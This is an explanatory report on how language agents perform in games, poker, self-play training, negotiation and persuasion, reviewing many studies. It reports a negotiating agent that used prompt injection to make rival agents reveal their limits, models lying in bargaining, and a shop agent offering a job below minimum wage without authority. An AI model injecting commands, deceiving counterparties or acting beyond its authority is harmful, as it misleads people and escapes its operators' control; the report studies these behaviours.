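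Game Arena, which Google DeepMind runs with the competition site Kaggle, is more systematic. Every model on its chess leaderboard plays every other model more than a hundred times, according to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, so a lucky draw matters much less than in a knockout tournament. The results give each model an Elo rating. In February 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in chess. They also led in Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to find the werewolves hidden among them by talking and voting. Google added two-player poker at the same time, starting with a tournament for the top eight models. The Gemini models are Google's own, and Google helps to run both contests they led, though the rules decide each game. The chess ratings come only from games between the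 models, so they don't show how the models would do against Stockfish, a specialised chess program.

Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) had 17 models play 20,000 hands of poker at ten-seat tables. GPT-5.2 came first, but GPT-5.1 had placed seven positions below the older GPT-5, so a newer model isn't always a better player. Styles ranging from cautious to aggressive did well. Luck strongly affected each 100-hand game, and the model that won with one seating plan went out early with another.

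### How far rankings depend on the game and the opponent

Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, matched ten open-weight models against each other in five short games, repeating each pairing 300 times. The table shows where three of the models ranked out of ten in three of the games. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each chooses whether to dare or swerve. In the production game, two firms each decide how much to make, and making more lowers the price for both. In the auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

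| Model | Chicken | Production game | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1, 3 billion parameters | 1st | 5th | 1st |
| Granite 4.1, 30 billion parameters | 2nd | 9th | 10th |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 9th | 1st | 2nd |

Some of these rankings depend on tiny differences. The top two models in Chicken were 0.2 points apart on a 100-point scale, which is within the margin of error. But Llama's fall from first to ninth is much too large to be luck. Larger models did only slightly better overall, with a correlation of 0.37 between size and score.

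A model's ranking also depends on its opponents. The 8-billion-parameter version of Granite dared in 96% of its rounds of Chicken and came last, while the two versions in the table never dared. Daring scores well if the opponent swerves and badly if the opponent also dares, so the same habit would have put it first against models that always swerve.

Mammadli and colleagues then tried to exploit these differences with programs that chose which model played each round against an unknown opponent. The best program learned from the results which models earned the most, but it did worse than using the best single model every time. When the opponent also switched models, versions designed for a changing opponent did no better than the ordinary one. The models were given information about only the current round, so the experiment can't show whether they would have adapted if they had remembered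 earlier ones. All ten were also much smaller than the leading commercial models.

### Reading opponents in hidden-role games

The largest of these contests was a competition at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, with 944 agents from 76 teams. Its organisers and entrants describe it in *MINDGAMES* (2026). It had four games:

- Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide their troops among battlefields
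- a three-player prisoner's dilemma, in which players talk before choosing whether to cooperate
- Codenames, in which teammates give each other one-word clues
- Secret Mafia, in which six players with secret roles argue about whom to vote out

The ratings came from TrueSkill, which estimates each agent's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate, and changes the estimate more after a surprising result.

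Many agents had trouble following the rules. In the final stage, half of the Secret Mafia games contained at least one error, such as an invalid move or an attempt to protect a player who was already out. An agent could therefore rise in the ranking because its opponents broke the rules. The Colonel Blotto ranking is more trustworthy because only 8.5% of its games had an error. The prisoner's dilemma games had none.

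Secret Mafia is the best test here of reading opponents, because the mafia know who is on their side and the villagers have to work it out. Language models found the villagers' task much harder. One team raised its win rate as villagers from 16% to 60% by redesigning its agent, while its win rate as mafia stayed between 88% and 96%. Several teams found that their models were reluctant to lie outright, so the mafia may have won mostly because the villagers were bad at catching them, rather than through skilled deception.

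Giving an agent more to remember about its opponents didn't always help. When one team added a memory and a step for deducing roles, the agent's win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%. After the team trained the model on a stronger model's games, the same design won 45% of its games. Training also mattered in the contest that combined the other three games. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on such games by reinforcement learning finished ahead of GPT-5, a far more capable model that had a carefully written prompt but no such training.

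### Poker against specialised programs

Poker provides the clearest evidence of how well language agents play in absolute terms. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had general models each play 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em against their company's program, which plays close to equilibrium. The models had no calculators or other tools. A statistical correction reduces the effect of luck on the scores, so about a tenth as many hands give the same precision.

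The scores are in big blinds, the larger of the two bets that players must make before they see their cards. If the big blind is £1, a player who loses 20 big blinds per 100 hands loses £20. The table also includes results for GPT-5.5 from *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026). Slumbot is a specialised program that won the last big computer poker competition, in 2018.

| Player | Big blinds lost per 100 hands |
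|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 136.2 |
| A program that always folds | 64.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.4 |
| Slumbot | 19.4 |
| GPT-5.3 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-5.5 with expert rules | 5.7 |

GPT-4 lost more than twice as much as it would have by folding every hand. GPT-5.3, released less than three years later, lost slightly less than Slumbot, although Slumbot played its match in 2022 and GTO Wizard's program may have improved since. The newest results don't show clear progress. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5.3, at 17.8, and the gap between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 is within the margins of error. Progress on this measure must also slow, because even a perfect player can do little better than break even against near-equilibrium play.

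The expert rules in the last row come from experienced poker players. Before each decision, a program identifies the type of situation, shows the model only the relevant advice and removes unreasonable choices. This roughly halved the losses of all three models that Li and colleagues tested. No solver (a program that computes near-equilibrium strategies) runs during the game, but the experts had learned from solvers, and their rules include how often to raise with each starting hand. The result therefore shows that a language model can apply expert knowledge well, but not that it can work out that knowledge itself.

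These losses may be smaller than the ones an adapting opponent would inflict. GTO Wizard's program plays the same strategy against everyone, so it punishes a player for choosing bad actions but not for choosing good actions in the wrong proportions. For example, when an opponent opens with a raise, GPT-5.3 raises again only with its very best hands. An observant player would start folding to that second raise, so GPT-5.3 would win little with its best cards. Provost and colleagues expect the models to be highly exploitable for this reason, as Foster found in matching pennies, but their benchmark can't measure exploitability.

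GPT-5.3 misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, usually by confusing cards of the same suit with cards of different suits. In one hand, Claude Opus 4.6 held a seven and a four, which gave it three fours, but said it had a king and a queen and "complete air with no pair". Better record-keeping would prevent these basic mistakes without improving the model's judgment of its opponents.

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that language models lost to traditional poker algorithms. The models relied on rules of thumb, misunderstood facts about the game, and often acted against their own reasoning, which the paper calls a "knowing–doing" gap. Wizwand's *Poker Gameplay Performance on Limit Texas Hold'em*, an automatically collected table of results, includes two sizes of Qwen2.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini. Every unaided model in the table has a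 negative average score, though o4-mini beat one of its four opponents. The smaller Qwen2.5's average rose from −121.6 to +45 after it was trained and given a solver to consult.

All of those models are older than the strongest ones in GTO Wizard's tests. Newer models seem to play better, but they faced a different opponent in a different form of the game, so their scores aren't comparable with the older models' scores. GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard* states that no language model has beaten its program.

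### Measuring adaptation during a match

If an agent adapts to its opponent, its winnings should rise as the match goes on. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) looked for this rise in *Instrumenting Failure*, testing three open-weight models with 12 to 14 billion parameters. The models played five small games, including two simplified forms of poker, against four programs that never changed their strategies, so a lasting rise in winnings would have to come from the model's own play.

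Each match lasted 2,000 hands, and the researchers repeated it ten times. In one version, the model received a summary of the match so far and a transcript of recent hands. The measure of adaptation amounts to

average reward in hands 1,001–2,000 − average reward in hands 1–1,000,

so a positive number means that the model earned more in the second half. (The paper subtracts the other way round.) Across 30 combinations of model, game and type of memory, none gave clear evidence that the model had adapted.

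The researchers then ran a simple adaptive program in the same matches. It counted the opponent's actions in each situation, assumed equilibrium play until it had evidence otherwise, and worked out a new best response every 50 hands. The table shows results against the easiest opponent to exploit, a program that always bets. The models' figures come from the version with the transcript.

| Game | Program's reward, hands 1–100 | Program's reward, hands 101–2,000 | Program's change between halves | Qwen's change | OLMo's change | Mistral's change |
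|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 0.14 | 0.34 | +0.04 | +0.06 | 0.00 | +0.03 |
| Leduc poker | 1.23 | 1.29 | −0.07 | −0.04 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Liar's Dice | 0.64 | 0.84 | +0.02 | −0.01 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| Goofspiel | 2.12 | 2.50 | +0.04 | −0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The program clearly learned in Liar's Dice, where its reward rose by almost a third, from about 0.64 to 0.84. But the rise came so early that it had little effect on the measure, which compares average reward in the first and second halves. The first-half average was about 0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.84 = 0.82, only 0.02 below the second half. A language model with a change near zero may therefore have learned nothing, or it may have learned as quickly as the program. Kingston and colleagues report this as a failure of the measure and plan to track the first hundred hands more closely.

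Adapting can also make a program play worse. Against the equilibrium player in Leduc poker, the adaptive program's average reward fell from −0.09 to −0.26. It had counted the opponent's bets without accounting for how they depended on the opponent's hidden card, so it misjudged the opponent's strategy and responded in ways that were easy to exploit.

The same study gives other reasons to doubt that these small models read their opponents well. Without memory, they sometimes ignored even their own cards. In 10 of the 38 cases where good play depends on the situation, the model always chose the same action when given the same options. This happened partly because the models were set to always give their most likely reply, and it became much rarer when the researchers allowed a little randomness.

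The researchers also asked the models to guess what the opponent was hiding. Qwen's action was a best response to its stated belief in 56% of decisions, compared with 38% for random choices, while OLMo did no better than chance. This resembles the gap between reasoning and action in the earlier poker study. However, the question about beliefs described a perfect opponent and the request for an action didn't, so the two answers may have been based on different opponents.

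### Comparison with strong people

None of these results shows a general model from 2026 matching strong human poker players without a solver, but they don't prove that the models are worse either. Provost and colleagues put a strong professional's winnings at around 5 big blinds per 100 hands, but that is against other people. Professionals might well lose to GTO Wizard's program too, and unless some of them play it under the same conditions, we can't tell whether they would do better or worse than GPT-5.5, which lost 13.2. The newest models in these poker tests are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so GPT-6.2 Astra and Opus 5.5 may play better.

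Specialised programs beat top poker professionals years ago, including Libratus in the two-player game and Pluribus with six players in 2019. Libratus needed over 15 million hours of processor time. General models have come much closer to such programs without comparable practice, which is evidence against an absolute limit on AI in this kind of game.

In June 2026, dev.fun (2026) announced that the best agents from its open poker tournament would play the professionals Tom Dwan and Daniel Cates. Entrants could connect their agents to solvers, so even a convincing win wouldn't show that a language model can beat a professional by itself.

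The evidence on hidden-role games is weaker still, because only AI agents played in Game Arena's Werewolf matches and in Secret Mafia. *MINDGAMES* reviews earlier studies, which found that language models were generally weak at deception in such games and used different strategies from people. Meta's Cicero reached human level in 2022 at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, but it combined a language model with a separate planning system. An agent that usually spots the liar among other language models might still miss a practised human liar, who, unlike the models, has not been trained to avoid lying.

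## Can self-play make language agents hard to exploit?

In self-play, a model learns a game by playing against copies of itself. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, some forms of self-play provably approach a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Self-play has also made language models better at games and mathematics, but the main results of that research don't show whether the models became harder to exploit.

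### How self-play works

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models on tic-tac-toe, a tiny form of poker called Kuhn poker, and a simple trading game. One round goes roughly as follows:

1. The model plays both sides of a game, with a prompt that tells it which side it is on.
2. The rules decide the result, which is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.
3. The training program subtracts the average result for that side of that game. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages +0.4, for example, a win counts as +0.6 and a loss as −1.4.
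4. The program adjusts the model towards the replies with positive scores, as in training with a verifier.
5. Both sides switch to the updated model, so the opponent improves along with the learner.

Step 3 stops the model from getting credit for the luck of moving first. When Liu and colleagues left out this step, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing.

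### Why self-play can go round in circles

Suppose a model learning rock-paper-scissors starts by playing rock. The next version plays paper, the best response to rock. The version after that plays scissors, and the one after that plays rock again. Although each version beats the one before it, the model has made no overall progress after three rounds.

The saved versions are much stronger together than any is alone. A player who picks one of the three at random each round plays every action a third of the time, which is the equilibrium. In larger games, each new version should learn to beat the average of all past play instead of only the latest version. In a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, that average then approaches equilibrium.

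The reason involves regret, which is how much more a player would have earned per round by using the best single strategy against everything the opponent did. For two players, A and B, in a zero-sum game,

exploitability of A's average strategy + exploitability of B's average strategy = A's regret + B's regret.

If each player's regret falls to 1p a round, neither player's average strategy can do more than 2p a round worse than its equilibrium result, whatever the opponent does. Many poker programs use a method that steadily lowers regret. In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) ran this method a million times on Leduc Hold'em, a six-card poker game, and brought exploitability below 0.000001.

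Self-play alone doesn't give language models this guarantee. The guarantee applies to the average of all versions from training, but developers usually release the last one. It also requires regret to keep falling, which ordinary training can't ensure in a large game. KataGo remained vulnerable to the ring attack even after a huge amount of self-play.

### Training against a population

Population training makes cycles less likely by giving the learner more varied opponents. The developer keeps past versions of the learner and trains exploiters solely to beat the current version. The learner then practises against a mixture of these opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that switches to paper would still meet an old version that plays scissors, so it would gain little.

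The best-known example is the league that DeepMind built in 2019 for AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game *StarCraft II*. AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games. Its main agents then played against themselves and past members of the league, and more often faced the opponents they struggled to beat. The league also included exploiters, agents trained to find weaknesses, some in the main agents only and others in the league as a whole. An exploiter didn't have to play well overall, as long as it found a weakness for the main agents to fix.

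AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level and ranked above 99.8% of active human players. It played its ranked games anonymously, so its opponents had little chance to study it. The ranking therefore doesn't show how it would have done against people who had practised against it for months.

A population also protects the learner only against weaknesses that some member finds. Go programs that had trained against a series of attackers still lost to new ones.

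### More players and shared interests

The guarantee doesn't extend to games with more than two players. In a three-player game, an agent can play its part of an equilibrium and still do badly if the other two change their strategies together.

Self-play has a different problem when agents share interests. Suppose two copies of an agent learn to drive by practising with each other, and both end up on the left. That is an equilibrium, since neither gains by moving to the right alone. If the agent then drives in France, it will crash, even though it never made a mistake in training. More practice with copies wouldn't help, because they all follow the same convention.

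Diplomacy has both problems. Seven players negotiate in private, form alliances and then move at the same time. A player who can't tell what others expect from an ally will struggle to find one. Meta's Cicero (2022) dealt with this by learning from records of human games. Its planning system searched for strong moves but penalised those that were unlikely under a model of human play. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average.

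Cicero's success shows that human data can make up for some of what self-play misses. But its opponents didn't know that one of the players was an AI and had no reason to look for its habits, so its success isn't evidence that it was hard to exploit.

### What self-play has done for language models

SPIRAL used self-play mainly to improve reasoning, not to produce an unbeatable player. Training on the three games raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%. Imitating 25,000 games played by a larger model raised it to only 39.7%.

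The model's average win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash across six games also rose, from 18.7% to 59.5%. Some of that gain may come from learning to follow the rules, because the untrained model did worse than random moves at both tic-tac-toe and poker. A version with ordinary instruction training and no self-play won 57.6% of its games. It also did better than the self-play model at the trading game (46.2% compared with 33.2%).

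During training, each version won about half of its games against the version from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the opponent kept up with the learner. But the win rate would also be near 50% if neither version were improving, so evidence of progress has to come from the tests against other opponents.

Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) compared training opponents in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*. Their model, Qwen2 with 7 billion parameters, played six games against an opponent that moved at random, a search program at several strengths, or itself. They scored each move by how often the model won after making it in a given position, and trained the model to prefer moves that won more than half the time. Self-play worked best because evenly matched games produced the most balanced mix of good and bad moves.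 Against a strong opponent, the model rarely found a good move to learn from.

The table shows the model's average win rates, with a draw counting as half a win.

| Opponent | Before training | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 52.4% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4 (an April 2024 version) | 28.4% | 54.8% |
| Search program | 5.8% | 10.6% |

These results allow a rough lower bound on exploitability, which the paper's main results don't report. The players took turns going first, so two equilibrium players would each average 50%. The search program, which hadn't trained against this model, averaged 89.4%, so an ideal opponent could gain at least 39 percentage points over equilibrium, apart from sampling error. Beating GPT-4 more than half the time is therefore weak evidence of how the model would do against a stronger opponent.

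A third round of training, against the previous version, slightly lowered the model's win rate. The researchers attribute the drop to overfitting, which may have narrowed the model's range of strategies.

*PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) used a population of four "teachers" that wrote programming problems and four "students" that solved them. All eight were small sets of adjustments to one 7-billion-parameter model. Teachers got a larger reward when their student failed more often, but no reward if it never succeeded, so they gained nothing by writing impossible problems. The system paired teachers and students with AlphaStar's matchmaking method and, every ten steps, replaced the weakest quarter of each group with altered copies of the strongest.

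When a single model wrote and solved its own problems, the problems became trivial. By step 100, it was writing programs that only multiplied a number by three. The population's problems kept getting harder, and the students' success rate rose and fell as each side caught up with the other. The population's members averaged 27.0% on LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming test, compared with 17.3% for the single model.

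The population needed more total computation than the single model, though each member had the same amount. A single teacher with a single student already beat the single model on most benchmarks, so separating the two roles produced much of the benefit. The researchers measured problem difficulty, ratings within the population and benchmark scores, but their main results don't include exploitability. A coding problem also can't adapt to the student's habits during a match, as a poker player can.

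*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the newest of these systems, which increases the variety of games. A language model writes new two-player games inside fixed templates that control the scoring and the hidden information. A model from a different family then programs the same game from the written rules, without seeing the first model's program. The system rejects the game if the two programs give different results for any test game. This produced 26 new games, which with SPIRAL's three and their variants made 336 versions.

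A 4-billion-parameter model first learned to imitate a larger, stronger model's games and then trained by playing against itself. Its average score on 13 reasoning benchmarks rose from 45.5% to 62.5% after imitation and to 64.9% after self-play, so most of the improvement came from imitation. The new games also helped, since the same two stages with only SPIRAL's games reached 62.5%.

Training on more games doesn't necessarily give a model more varied opponents. A GameSmith model can practise 29 kinds of game while playing only copies of itself. GameSmith's main results are reasoning scores, and neither those nor win rates on new games would measure how much a trained attacker could gain against the model.

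SPIRAL and GameSmith both include Kuhn poker, which is small enough that researchers can calculate a best response exactly and so could measure exploitability in that game before and after training. Until someone does, better evidence comes from studies that trained attackers against their agents, such as the one on Liar's Poker.

### Writing a program to play the game

A language model can also write a program that plays in its place. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind had Gemini 3.5 Flash write and improve such programs through repeated trial and selection. Each program had a general method for looking ahead, plus knowledge about the particular game. A program that clearly beat the current opponent became the next opponent. One run tested about 6,400 programs and would cost roughly $5,400 at the model's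 list prices.

The researchers calculated exploitability exactly for three small games with hidden information. The general search method made the programs less exploitable in all three. In Leduc poker it did better with 100 simulated games per move than a standard search method did with 1,000. Adding game knowledge gave the following results, where lower is better:

| Program | Leduc poker | Liar's Dice |
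|---|---|---|
| With evolved advice on moves and positions | 0.9074 | 0.4748 |
| With evolved guesses about hidden cards or dice as well | 1.2074 | 0.5703 |

Both programs are still very exploitable. In Leduc poker, each player puts in one chip before the deal, so a player who folded to every bet would lose at most one chip a hand. An ideal opponent would win 0.91 chips a hand from the better program and 1.21 from the other. In Liar's Dice, an ideal opponent would win about 74% of games against the better program, assuming a win is worth 1 and a loss −1.

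Guessing at hidden cards made the programs worse because the guesses relied on the opponent's past actions. If a program has learned that a raise usually means a strong card, an opponent can mislead it by raising with a weak one. Any agent takes the same risk when it tries to read an opponent who knows how the agent reasons.

Selection rewarded programs for winning, not for being hard to exploit, so the result may understate what this approach could achieve. The programs were also far from the best, losing to specialised programs at medium and high settings in nearly every game. Methods that almost eliminate exploitability in Leduc poker are already public, so an agent that recognised the game could write one instead of inventing its own.

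### Playing safe or exploiting weak opponents

Equilibrium play is safe, but it doesn't take full advantage of an opponent's mistakes. StratFormer, a small specialised network rather than a language model, is designed to exploit such mistakes without becoming too vulnerable.

Caen and colleagues trained it on Leduc Hold'em in two phases. In the first, the agent played the equilibrium strategy while the network learned to predict what its opponents would do. In the second, it learned a mixture of equilibrium play and the best response to each opponent. The weight on equilibrium play was

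0.35 × (1 − opponent's exploitability ÷ 0.40),

or zero if the opponent's exploitability was above 0.40. Against an opponent with an exploitability of 0.20, for example, equilibrium play got 17.5% of the weight. Against one at 0.50, the network learned only the best response.

The table gives average winnings in big blinds per hand against four of the test opponents.

| Opponent | Opponent's exploitability | StratFormer | Equilibrium play |
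|---|---|---|---|
| Raises far too often | 1.26 | +0.839 | +0.018 |
| Plays too many hands and raises often | 0.60 | +0.220 | +0.027 |
| Calls slightly too often | 0.23 | −0.165 | +0.006 |
| Plays the equilibrium | 0 | −0.086 | −0.037 |

Against the twelve opponents that made mistakes, StratFormer earned an average of 0.106 more per hand than equilibrium play. Much of that gain came from the player who raised far too often, and without that opponent the average falls to about 0.04. StratFormer did worst against the player who called slightly too often, probably because it bluffed too much against someone who rarely folded.

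Caen and colleagues regard StratFormer's small loss against equilibrium play as evidence of safety, but this is a weak test. An equilibrium player doesn't try to exploit anyone, so even someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors would break even against one. To find out how safe StratFormer is, researchers would need to train opponents against it, including one that pretends to be weak and then changes its strategy.

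### What if there is no simulator?

All these methods depend on a simulator that can play thousands of games and a rule that decides who won. Sceptics can reasonably object that negotiation and politics lack both. Zhang and colleagues list negotiation and human opponents among the things they didn't study, and Creus Castanyer and colleagues leave open whether their method would work with weaker verifiers.

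The objection is stronger for politics than for negotiation. When an agent buys flour for a bakery, the price gives it a fairly clear score, but it lacks a realistic seller to practise with. In SPIRAL's trading game, one side wins and the other loses, whereas real buyers and sellers can both gain from a deal and may want to deal with each other again. In a campaign for a new law, people may not even agree on what counts as winning, and the other side can bring in new allies or change the procedure. GameSmith's check can confirm that two programs follow the same written rules, but not that those rules describe a real parliament.

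Language models could play the missing people. A developer might give a thousand simulated sellers different costs, deadlines and temperaments, and fit their behaviour to records of real sales, much as Cicero's developers used human games. But the agent may learn to beat the simulation instead of real sellers. If the simulated sellers always give in after a third refusal, the agent will learn to refuse three times, and a real seller may walk away after the second. In a small example from SPIRAL, a model that trained only against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite raised its win rate against it from 0% to 62.5%, but its broader gains levelled off. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model exploiting a fixed opponent.

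Variety helps only if the simulated people differ in the ways that real people do. StratFormer practised against 50 opponents and was tested on new ones, but the researchers had made both groups by altering the same equilibrium strategy. The test doesn't show how it would do against people, who may make different kinds of mistakes. A thousand simulated sellers based on one language model could likewise all have the same weaknesses.

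Simulated people are probably more useful for finding an agent's weaknesses than for teaching it to win. If a simulated seller discovers a message that makes the agent overpay, a real seller can send the same message, so the weakness is worth fixing. But a tactic that works on simulated sellers might fail on real ones, and developers can find that out only by trying it with people. An agent that resists every simulated seller may also still fall for something that none of them tried.

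## Can agents bargain, persuade and see through deception?

Agents have done about as well as trained business students when bargaining against them, and in text chats they have changed people's minds more than debate champions did. They have done worse when customers tried to trick them.

### What bargaining studies measure

Suppose a bakery would pay up to £900 for a second-hand oven, and the oven's owner would accept anything above £700. The £200 between their limits is the surplus, which they divide by agreeing on a price. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) defines the buyer's share as

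(buyer's limit − price) ÷ (buyer's limit − seller's limit).

At £760, the buyer gets (900 − 760) ÷ 200 = 70% of the surplus and the seller gets 30%. These shares are the value each side claims, while the total surplus is the value they create together. They can sometimes increase that total. If delivery would cost the seller £20 and save the buyer £80, including it raises the surplus from £200 to £260. Researchers also count how many negotiations end in a deal, because an agent that demands nearly all the surplus earns nothing when the other side walks away.

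Researchers can calculate these scores because they choose both limits themselves. In a real sale, the bakery never finds out how low the owner would have gone, so bargaining is much easier to verify in an experiment than in business.

### Agents against other agents

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson et al., 2025) reports a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. Each negotiated with all the others over a chair's price, a lease and a job offer, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations.

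Agents instructed to be warm reached deals more often, and so earned more in the lease and job negotiations, but they claimed less of the value per deal. Agents instructed to be dominant claimed more per deal but created less value with the other side.

The agent that claimed the most value relied on prompt injection, which means putting commands in a message for the other side's model to obey. Its messages got opponents to reveal what they were willing to offer. Opponents rated the experience of negotiating with it among the worst 4% in the competition, which lowered its overall ranking. The overall winner worked through its goals, limits and likely counteroffers before negotiating, and had safeguards to stop opponents from extracting this plan. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed.

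Other studies have compared how well different models bargain. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees, making 186 real deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran three simulated versions of the market, two of which randomly gave some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

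People represented by Haiku didn't seem to notice that they had done worse. They rated their deals as fair as Opus users rated theirs. Of the 28 people who were represented once by each model, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that chance could easily produce.

A stronger model doesn't always get a better price. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyers with weaker agents paid roughly 2% more. But *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, found that more capable models tended to produce more balanced deals, so buyers didn't necessarily get better terms by using one. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between a model's size and its bargaining results.

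### Agents against people

In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 negotiated with students in a negotiation course at an American business school. The students had course credit, feedback and a cash lottery as incentives. In 68 negotiations over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus on average.

GPT-5 was always the buyer and the student always the seller, so some of this lead could come from being the buyer. Zhu and colleagues also had students negotiate with each other, but in a different scenario, so those results can't show how a human would have done in GPT-5's place.

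In a second test, students and GPT-5 held 40 negotiations over several issues in a job offer, taking turns in each role. The students had just been coached in this kind of negotiation, and GPT-5 had extra software for tracking the other side's preferences and planning its next move. GPT-5 took 46.2% of the surplus, which is less than half, but the gap was small enough that it could be due to chance.

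In a similar job negotiation, pairs of students created 87% of the maximum possible value, pairs of GPT-5 agents 96%, and pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents 80%. With the extra software, the Opus 4.5 pairs reached 90%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the students' result.

These results are evidence against an absolute limit in short negotiations with fixed payoffs, and they don't show a clear limit relative to people either. But each negotiation lasted at most six rounds, and a student who lost to GPT-5 had no later round in which to use what they had learned.

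Agents may also do well without much strategy. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, gave agents information about what the other side wanted. The agents understood it early and accurately, but didn't reliably get better terms. They often gave the other side something it valued without asking for enough in return. The opening offers largely determined the final deal. Language models playing poker had a similar gap between their reasoning and their actions.

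Models bluff when they bargain, although several teams in the Secret Mafia contest found them reluctant to lie. In *PieArena*, an AI judge put Gemini 3 Pro's lie rate at about 40% and Grok 4's at about 11%. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to claim slightly more of the deal's value. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 23% when it negotiated several issues and 50% when it negotiated only price, perhaps because claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check.

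### Persuading people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with five groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either a person or an AI system arguing for it, and rated it again. Participants weren't told which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

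The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group.

| Persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
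| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

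Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

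In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p, so Claude's effect was more than three times as large. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5p to 11.6p. The 14.7p difference is more certain, with a range of 11.3p to 18.1p.

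### Did the AI persuade people against their own interest?

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The opinion experiments don't test that. The donation experiment comes closer because giving costs money, but the most anyone could lose was £1, and many people are glad to help a children's charity. A better test would have AI systems and trained people try to talk participants into a choice that leaves them clearly worse off and helps no cause they care about, such as swapping a £20 voucher for a £10 one.

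The results do count against the broader claim that skilled people are already about as persuasive as anyone can be. They don't show how AI compares with people who use AI, because the researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human messages. Much of the AI's lead came from writing speed, so letting canvassers use AI to draft replies might remove most of that lead.

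Also, nobody in these chats argued the other side, whereas a voter in an election who hears 37 claims from one campaign may hear 37 from its rival the same evening.

### Shopkeepers and their customers

An agent that runs a shop has to deal with whatever customers try. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office where a Claude agent, "Claudius", managed stock and prices. In the first phase, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, employees talked the agent into steep discounts and got it to sell them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. The shop lost money over time, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius.

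In the second phase, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and had better tools and instructions. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the agent became reliable at ordinary sales. But employees found new ways to fool it:

- **Unsupported claims.** In a vote on a name for the shop's AI chief executive, one employee claimed that a whole department had backed his choice. Claudius believed him without evidence and ended up announcing that a member of staff had won the job itself.
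- **Plausible business proposals.** An engineer offered a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and its AI manager were ready to agree until another employee told them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958.
- **Reports of an emergency.** When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It had no authority to hire anyone.

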